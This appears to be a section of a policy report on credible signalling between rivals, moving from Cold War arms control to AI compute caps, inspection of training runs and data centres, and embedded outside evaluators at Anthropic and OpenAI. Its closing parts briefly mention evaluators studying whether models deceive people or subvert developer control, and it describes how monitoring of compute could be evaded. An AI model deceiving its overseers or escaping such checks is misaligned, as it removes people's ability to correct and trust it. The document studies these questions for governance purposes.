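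Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) offers a reason why people in the same government disagreed. She argues that leaders pay most attention to vivid evidence, such as their own impressions from meetings, and to whatever fits their existing theories, while intelligence agencies concentrate on what they are organised to count, above all weapons and troops. She finds that Reagan and Shultz came to see Soviet intentions as less hostile during Reagan's second term, while the agencies continued to judge Moscow largely by its forces. The September 1989 estimate fits her account, because it described the troop cuts mainly in terms of the extra time the Soviets would need to prepare an attack.

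It is hard to tell from documents whether an official overlooked a piece of evidence or considered it and remained unconvinced. Agencies also count tanks because governments ask them to, so their reports may not show everything their analysts believed. An experiment avoids part of this difficulty by giving everyone the same signal. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports such an experiment with members of Israel's parliament. The politicians' views of a signal's credibility depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. The signals were about resolve, so the result may not apply fully to reassurance.

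### Experiments on discounting

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. To study it, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons, and varied only who had supposedly proposed it. When they attributed the plan to Reagan, 90% of people thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

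Part of that gap of 46 percentage points is reasonable, since a Soviet leader was more likely than an American one to propose terms that suited Moscow. But the terms were identical, and the size of the gap suggests that many people judged the plan mostly by who proposed it.

People also differ in how far new evidence moves them. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who had needed reassurance least changed their beliefs most, so costly signals drove opinion further apart. Walsh expected the reverse, because hawks and doves who update rationally should converge if credible signals keep arriving. According to Kydd, American opinion about Gorbachev did broadly converge. It had several years to do so, and the president who vouched for Gorbachev was a conservative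 with a long record of hostility to communism, whereas the Iran agreement had no comparable sponsor.

Some discounting occurs even without ideology or a history of conflict. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game, theory predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The real pairs cooperated much less often. Each session repeated the game between 24 and 43 times, and the players' behaviour changed little with practice.

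### Features that arrived together

Three steps are not enough to show which feature changed American minds. Most of the ratings rose between 1985 and 1988, but so did the number of summits, the pace of Soviet reform and the signs of economic trouble. Someone who thought asymmetry explained the change would have expected roughly the same events as someone who credited personal trust.

By a rough calculation, a feature could easily match Washington's response by chance. If a coin toss decided whether a feature was strong or not strong in each of the three steps, the feature would match the response (one step dismissed, two credited) one time in eight. With five features, there is a 49% chance that at least one would match and a 12% chance that at least two would, as verifiability and asymmetry did. Real features tend to rise and fall together, which makes a double match even more likely. To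 separate the features, a researcher would need quite different cases, such as a one-sided and irreversible concession by a government that allowed no inspection.

### The secret biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons but had no routine inspections. It then built up a large secret programme to develop them, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme continued through the test moratorium, the INF Treaty and the troop cuts.

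Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders raised it with Gorbachev in 1990, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992. How much Gorbachev knew in his first years is disputed. A rival would have been alarmed to learn either that he was hiding the programme or that he could not control it.

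The programme cannot explain what Washington believed before late 1989, but it limits what anyone should conclude from those beliefs. Americans who inferred from the treaty and the troop cuts that Moscow was giving up its means of surprise attack in Europe were largely right, but those who inferred that Moscow now kept its treaties were wrong. Inspectors could count missiles at agreed sites, but they had no right to enter Biopreparat's laboratories.

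### Applying the record to other technologies

The firmest lesson is that a rival has little reason to be reassured by a halt that the sender can end with one order, especially if the sender asks for an equal halt in return. This follows from the logic of costly signals and does not depend on anything specific to nuclear tests. The moratorium is consistent with this lesson, although Washington had other reasons to refuse.

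The evidence moderately supports the claim that a rival will believe a unilateral cut in offensive capability if it can watch the cut happen. That evidence comes from missiles and tank divisions, which are large, easy to count and of little civilian use. The claim is less secure for technologies whose civilian and military facilities look alike, as Soviet laboratories did. Openness at home probably helps too, and may have to come first, but the evidence for this comes from one country whose reforms were unusually deep.

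The Soviet case gives no basis for ranking the five features or for saying how much of each is enough. It also does not justify extending trust from one technology to another. American inspectors were still checking railcars at Votkinsk when Pasechnik told the British about the laboratories.

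## A cap on training compute

Developers need computing power (compute), algorithms and data to build more capable AI models. Most proposals to limit AI would limit compute, because it is the easiest of the three to count. A developer can state its training compute as a number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, whereas a better algorithm may be an idea short enough to send in an email. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of such limits, adds that a limit on compute can take effect before a dangerous capability exists.

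The hardware also comes from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips use. The limit would directly affect few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year.

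### Limits on runs and limits on chips

A compute cap can limit either the FLOP used to train any one model or the chips that a country or developer may have. A cap on chips is usually a limit on computing speed, measured in FLOP per second. For example, a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A cap on single runs leaves a developer free to buy more chips and do many permitted runs at once. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 more than 20 times a month. A cap on chips is more restrictive because it also limits experiments and the service a company can offer customers.

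Existing laws set compute thresholds rather than caps. A developer that crosses a threshold faces extra scrutiny but can train as large a model as it likes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and one of 10^26 FLOP in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked.

Draft treaties go further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips, though they accept that the political will does not yet exist. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten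 compare, the strict caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI hardware and models. The strictest proposed cap would limit runs to one five-hundredth of that size, and the loosest to twice that size. Some newer models may have used more compute, but developers often keep the figure secret, and Epoch AI has had to infer it for several models from their test scores. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

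### What the leader would forgo

If the American government forbade training runs above 10^26 FLOP and asked nothing of China in return, American developers could use only a fifth of Grok 4's training compute for any one model. They would also fall further behind the trend each year. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate an unrestricted developer's largest run would be 25 times its present size in two years. American companies have also been building capacity for much larger runs. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

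However, the final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. If the 2024 pattern continued, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A hostile government could obey the cap and use the remaining chips to look for better methods.

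A cap can also require little sacrifice if it matches what the developer already planned to do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it was getting better returns from other kinds of training. If OpenAI had announced a cap at that point, outsiders could have mistaken a commercial decision for restraint.

It is also unclear whether a cap would hurt a hostile state more than a benign one. Unlike Gorbachev's forward tank divisions, a very large AI model could help with medicine and commerce as well as weapons, so a benign state would also lose by giving it up. The difference is clearest for a state that wants a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, because such a state would probably need the largest models most.

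Even that difference could disappear if the largest models endangered their own makers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, could lead to war, loss of control over the system or a dangerous concentration of power at home. Leaders who believed this would find a cap easier to accept. But a hostile state would have the same reason to stop, so its cap would reveal less about its intentions towards its rivals.

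### Who holds the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap in ownership is wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70% of AI compute, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

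The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The world total was then about 20 million H100 equivalents. The median estimate would raise China's share to 8% to 9%, and the highest would raise it to about 13%.

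China would find it hard to catch up using only chips it makes itself. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American chip exports could narrow the gap faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, says that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

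This imbalance means that the same cap sends a different message depending on who declares it. If each country were limited to 15% of the world's present AI compute, the United States would have to give up almost four-fifths of its chips, while China could increase its stock by half. If China declared this ceiling alone, it would give up nothing for now. Its cap would be informative only if it ruled out something within reach, such as buying H200s that Washington was willing to sell.

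An American proposal to freeze both countries at their present levels would have the opposite problem, because it would preserve America's lead of about seven to one. Beijing would have good reason to see it as self-serving, much as American officials in 1985 thought an equal halt to nuclear tests would favour Moscow.

A single company's cap would do little to reassure a foreign government. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. If one of them capped its training runs, the others could soon overtake it, and China would still face about the same amount of American AI.

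### Idle, dismantled and unbuilt capacity

A government can withdraw a declared cap with one order, and the chips to exceed it would already be in place. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the whole site trained one model at 40% of its top speed, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days and match Grok 4's training compute in three weeks. A rival might have less warning of a breakout than it would have had of new Soviet nuclear tests.

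Switching the chips off delays a restart only a little, because the owner still has working chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to power down hardware whose use nobody could verify, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off, making a restart easier to notice. Idle chips lose value as better ones appear, but that is only an installment cost, like the one Moscow incurred during the test moratorium.

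Dismantling the chips would take longer to undo, though perhaps not much longer. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the year-end stock had been added that year. A country whose stock had grown at that rate could scrap half of it and replace the loss in about nine months. Global production has risen since then. The Soviet Union would probably have needed years to rebuild its SS-20 force.

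Scrapping chips would be harder for China to reverse, because it could not easily buy or make replacements. The country with the most chips could send the strongest signal by giving them up, but it could also replace them fastest.

Leaving data centres unbuilt gives a rival more warning, because construction is slow and easy to see. Limiting chip production would be the most lasting restraint. That should be feasible while so few companies can make chips, but the United States could not do it alone, because some of the essential factories and machines are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

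### How a cap ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If this efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, after t years a fixed cap C allows a model as capable as one that needed C × g^t operations when the cap began. For example, if efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP allows, after two years, a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, that figure rises to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

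Researchers disagree about the true rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, gives a range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates. One, by Ho and colleagues, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Another used the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This is only indirect evidence about training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined models' test results, training compute and release dates to reach a central estimate of six times a year, or nine times for the models with the best algorithms.

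| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain (range) | What a cap of 10^26 FLOP buys after two years, in FLOP at the starting efficiency (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8–6.3) | 7.2 × 10^26 (3.2 × 10^26 to 4.0 × 10^27) |
| Prices of openly available models | 3.2 times (1.5–6.8) | 1.0 × 10^27 (2.4 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^27) |
| Test results and training compute | 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 |
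| The same, for the best algorithms | 9 times (3–40) | 8.1 × 10^27 (9 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^29) |

If training efficiency triples each year, developers held to 10^26 FLOP could match a model of Grok 4's size and original efficiency after about 18 months. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would take them about 11 months.

These averages may be a poor guide to the future because progress has been uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change, replacing an older network design with the transformer, which today's language models are based on. It also found much smaller gains for small models than for large ones. A strict cap might therefore stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

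A fixed cap on training compute still slows developers as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency triples and compute grows fivefold each year, an unrestricted developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 225 in two years (25 × 9), while a capped developer's grows by a factor of only 9. But the capped developer still makes progress, so the cap would not satisfy a rival that wanted the sender's AI to stay at a fixed level.

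The sender would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady. A limit that began at 10^26 FLOP would need to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years if efficiency tripled each year, or to 2.8 × 10^24 if it rose sixfold a year. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. A timetable of reductions announced in advance would probably reassure a rival more, because the rival could check whether the sender kept to it. The INF Treaty did not need such revisions because its limit was zero.

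### Post-training and inference

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then improve them through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the finished model. A developer can often get better answers by using more compute for inference, for example by letting the model work on a problem for longer.

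*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can fail, because reinforcement learning and inference have become more important. For example, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

A government could deal with post-training by counting every operation that goes into a model before its release. It would also have to count the compute behind any older model that the developer built on. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a threshold:

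- further training of a smaller existing model
- reusing parts of existing models
- enlarging an existing model
- spending more compute than usual on inference

Inference is harder to cover with a limit on training. *Beyond Training* found that every existing threshold regime it examined applied to training compute and none imposed duties on inference. A country that kept to its training cap could still run many more copies of its best model, or give each copy more time to work. Its capacity to do so can also grow faster than one would expect from its chip count. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

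A cap on installed chips limits both training and inference, so it avoids most of these gaps. But it would also restrict ordinary commercial use, which makes it much harder for a government to accept. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on pre-training but expect that agreements may later have to cover the other stages.

### How a unilateral American cap rates

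Little else in American policy suggests a wider move towards restraint, so a cap would look isolated. Washington has revoked the order that set the 10^26 threshold, and OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A cap would be more convincing if companies had already cancelled chip orders or abandoned half-built data centres.

| Feature | Declared cap of 10^26 FLOP per run | Cap on chips, with the surplus dismantled |
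|---|---|---|
| Cost | Partial: it rules out the largest models but leaves experiments and inference alone | Strong: it limits every use of AI, including those a hostile state would want |
| Irreversibility | Weak: one order and a few days of computing could break it | Partial: the owner might need months to replace the chips |
| Verifiability | Weak without inspectors: outsiders cannot see what chips are computing | Partial: large sites are visible, but small stores of chips are easier to hide |
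| Asymmetry | Strong: the United States leads and asks for nothing | Strong, for the same reason |
| Consistency with domestic change | Weak: companies are still expanding quickly | Weak at the outset, though cancelled construction would help |

A declared cap on the compute used in training runs would be about as easy to reverse as the Soviet nuclear test moratorium, but the leader in AI would make the larger sacrifice.

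### The count-and-cap objection

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject compute limits in principle, calling it a category error to apply "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI. They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this phrase. They argue that a missile is a weapon wherever it is, but one AI model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, and inspectors would see no change in the inventory. They also believe that China favours arms control because it is behind and would cheat.

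The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reach a similar conclusion about verification without assuming either side is dishonest. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI's civilian and military uses look alike and are closely connected, so inspectors who saw enough to confirm compliance would probably also learn commercial and military secrets.

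Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. A cap could then apply to a few huge projects and leave ordinary uses alone. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or needed much less compute. The efficiency estimates suggest that compute needs are already falling, which weakens their case.

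Supporters of thresholds also argue, more modestly, that compute is an imperfect but usable stand-in for risk. Scher and Thiergart would prefer rules based on whether a developer can show that its system is safe, but they think the science is not yet good enough. Other defenders cited in *Beyond Training* want to combine any threshold with tests of what models can do and monitoring after release.

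This is a reasonable answer for a regulator, who needs only a rough way to choose which models to examine. It is less satisfactory for a rival government trying to judge intentions. A limit on FLOP applies equally to medical research and weapons design, so a rival would learn that the sender had accepted slower progress, but not what the sender planned to do with the AI it had.

Dodge and Hochberg's objection also creates a difficulty for their own policy. They want the United States to deny advanced chips to China, which would cap another country's compute and require officials to know where the chips go. If governments can count chips well enough to enforce export controls, they can probably count them well enough to support a treaty limit on large data centres. At present they do not count them very well for either purpose. The highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China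 is more than five times the lowest.

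## Inspection of AI training runs and data centres

A cap on training compute is hard to believe if nobody outside the country can check it. Inspectors would have to establish that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that it is doing no large-scale computing it has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on these two claims. The working paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not yet gone through formal peer review.

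A country could defeat the first claim by lying about a training run, or by describing it honestly and hoping that inspectors would overlook the rule it broke. It could defeat the second by running extra work on chips the inspectors knew about, or by keeping chips they did not know about. A careful violator would choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors could catch 90% of each of three kinds of violation but only 20% of the fourth, their chance of catching such a violator would be about 20%.

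Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Smaller jobs are hard to distinguish from measurement error, and looking for them would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers. Inspection could therefore help verify a limit on the largest training runs, but it would be much less useful for checking a promise about small ones.

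### Watching the chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check both claims. Three monitor the chips and three rely on people.

Security features built into the chips would make them record the jobs they run. One feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. Another feature, confidential computing, keeps information encrypted and releases it only to a program that both sides have approved. An inspector could use it to test a developer's model without seeing the model or revealing the test to the developer.

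On-chip features would give inspectors the fullest view, because the chip handles the code and data directly. But inspectors would have to trust a chip that the inspected country controls and may have made. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Designers also usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

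Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Analysts would compare the sample with the traffic that the declared job should produce, and a large undeclared job would leave traffic that the declared job could not explain. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips, while taps placed further from the chips would capture less. The host would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

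Analog sensors measure physical signs of computing, such as power use and heat. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a site had done, subtract the declared jobs and see what was left over. To confirm that the declared jobs were real, they would re-run random segments on separate computers and check that the results roughly matched.

Sensor readings are imprecise, and a small percentage error at a huge site can hide a lot of computing. If the margin of error were 5% (an invented figure), the owner of the New Carlisle data centre could divert the equivalent of 35,000 of its roughly 700,000 H100s without exceeding it. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 83 days.

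### Relying on people

Building large AI models takes large teams. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A government that wanted to hide a big project would have to keep many people quiet, and the other three layers make use of that difficulty.

A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, so they could recognise false statements. It would also give them regular in-person meetings with inspectors, which would make it harder for the host to silence them. Interviewers would ask agreed questions of staff, including those who did not want to reveal anything, and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. National intelligence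 agencies can look for violations without the host's cooperation by recruiting sources, intercepting communications and breaking into computer networks.

A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three layers that rely on people. These layers may therefore fail together, so they protect less than three independent checks would. They will also weaken if developers use AI to do more of the work and need fewer employees. But people can expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, since tampering with a chip design or a sensor usually takes accomplices.

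The six layers also differ in how soon governments could use them and in what they might give away.

| Layer | Readiness in 2025 | What the host might expose |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Basic versions were common, but probably not secure enough | Little if the protection worked, but models, data and code if it failed |
| Network taps | Engineers still had to design suitable devices and the software to analyse the traffic | Samples of internal traffic, and more if a tap had a hidden spying function |
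| Analog sensors | Engineers still had to solve technical problems and build computers that both sides trusted | Little from power readings, but models, data and code when inspectors re-ran a job |
| Whistleblower programmes | Governments could set them up fairly quickly | Anything an employee disclosed beyond the agreed subject |
| Interviews | Governments could start them fairly quickly | Answers that strayed beyond the agreed questions |
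| National intelligence | Agencies already did this work | Whatever the agencies managed to obtain |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident of catching large violations. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances.

### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart organise the problem around three goals: locating AI compute, showing that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine.

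Locating compute is the most practical of these. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without new technology, if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several locations.

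Random sampling makes a list of chips fairly easy to check. If a country declared a million chips but had secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who looked for 300 chips chosen at random from the list would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 2,000 were missing, they would have to look for about 1,500 for the same chance. Sampling cannot reveal chips that were never on the list, such as those smuggled into China.

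It is much harder to show that known chips are not training a large model. The owner could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could re-run parts of the work, but only on computers that both sides trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to users but not the much larger volume of data that a big training run needs to exchange. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

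When inspectors test a model, the host could give them a safer one than it actually uses. Confidential computing could confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable, so even a result from the right model might be weak evidence of what it can do.

Much of this work builds on a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the record. They would also track the supply of chips to keep developers from training on undeclared ones.

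Developers and officials have since tried out parts of such a system. Programmers have released a limited open-source version of the signed certificates, and Nvidia and Huawei are among the companies that have built or announced chips with confidential computing. The UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot of private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A successful pilot with a willing company does not show that the test would withstand a government trying to defeat it. According to Baker and colleagues, many of the other technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested in mid-2025.

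### A data centre and a missile plant

Some of the conditions that let American inspectors monitor the Votkinsk missile plant also apply to AI. The largest data centres take up a lot of space, draw a great deal of power and give off heat, so satellites can help find them. They also depend on specialised suppliers, whose records and employees could reveal a hidden site.

The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than Soviet missile production was, so the best place to monitor them may be TSMC's factories, where inspectors could register each chip before it left. Inspectors would still have to track the chips afterwards, because a person can carry an AI chip by hand, whereas an SS-20 missile needed a special vehicle.

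The comparison with Votkinsk fails because inspectors at the gate of a data centre would learn nothing about what it had produced. At Votkinsk they could measure a missile as it left, but a finished AI model is a file that its owner can copy any number of times and send over a network. Inspectors would need to know what the chips inside the data centre were doing, but the Americans at Votkinsk never had the right to enter the plant.

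Inspecting AI also differs from inspecting missiles because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, and at some point a violation becomes too small for inspectors to notice. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely. They see inspection as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

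### Transparency and security

Inspection can fail even when the technology works, because a government may fear what the inspectors will learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2019 that arms control is so rare mainly because of this problem. An agreement needs enough transparency for each side to detect cheating, but the same transparency can expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Sometimes no level of inspection can reveal cheating without also exposing too much.

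Inspections strong enough to deter cheating can leak too many secrets for the host government to accept. In a hypothetical example, the host gains 30 points if it cheats undetected and loses 70 if inspectors catch it, so it has no expected gain from cheating once the chance of being caught reaches 30%. It also loses one point in leaked secrets for each percentage point of that chance, and the agreement is worth 20 points to it. The host will therefore refuse any inspection with more than a 20% chance of catching cheating, and no agreement is possible. If better technology halved the leaks, the host could accept up to a 40% chance, and inspections with a 30% to 40% chance would suit both sides.

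AI makes the conflict worse because much of a developer's advantage is in files. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers set in training, would have the model itself, whereas learning the dimensions of a missile would still have left a spy with the work of building one. This is one reason Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their "dead zone" for arms control.

Baker and colleagues propose reducing the leaks with a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help to guard. The inspectors supply the chips so that they can trust the results. The host controls everything that leaves the room, including cables, storage devices and people, and lets out only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". This keeps the inspectors from taking away any secrets the host puts into the cluster. Engineers would still have to build such a cluster and convince two hostile governments that it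 was secure.

The two sides could begin by sharing less sensitive information. Baker and colleagues note that the location and ownership of data centres reveal much less than the work done inside them, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. If AI rivals exchanged lists of their chips and allowed visits to count them, each would learn how much the other could train without learning its training methods.

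### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since September 2026 two American companies have begun to admit outsiders, though they chose the outsiders themselves. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

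Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. The company acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Anthropic was to pay Accenture directly, and the two firms already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

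In October Anthropic also let in six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and takes no payment from developers for its work. They received offices, company computers and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may redact some information, such as customer data and how its models are built. METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported.

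OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. Their assignments are narrower:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
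- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics said that this fell short of Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

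A separate METR study of Anthropic, begun before the September pledges, gives an early idea of what such access can produce. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also judged that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

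METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman described between states arose here between a company and the report's readers.

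METR's finding about the risk report is some evidence that METR is independent, because an evaluator under Anthropic's control would have had little reason to contradict the company. The evidence is not conclusive, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may have welcomed news of faster progress.

### What a foreign rival would still not know

Even an honest American evaluator would leave most of Beijing's questions unanswered. Chinese officials could not confirm that METR was free of pressure from the American government, and they could not read the redacted evidence. Anthropic withheld that evidence to keep it from competitors, and Chinese developers are among those it would least want to see it.

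The evaluators study whether AI models deceive people or escape control, and whether a developer's safeguards work. A rival government would instead want to know how large the training runs are and whether the armed forces will use the results. The American invitation to Nevada in July 1985 was similarly irrelevant to a test ban.

Embedded evaluators also cannot rule out large undeclared training runs or data centres. They work only at companies that invite them and have no right to search other companies' data centres or secret government projects. They could report no problems at OpenAI while a military carried out a large training run elsewhere.

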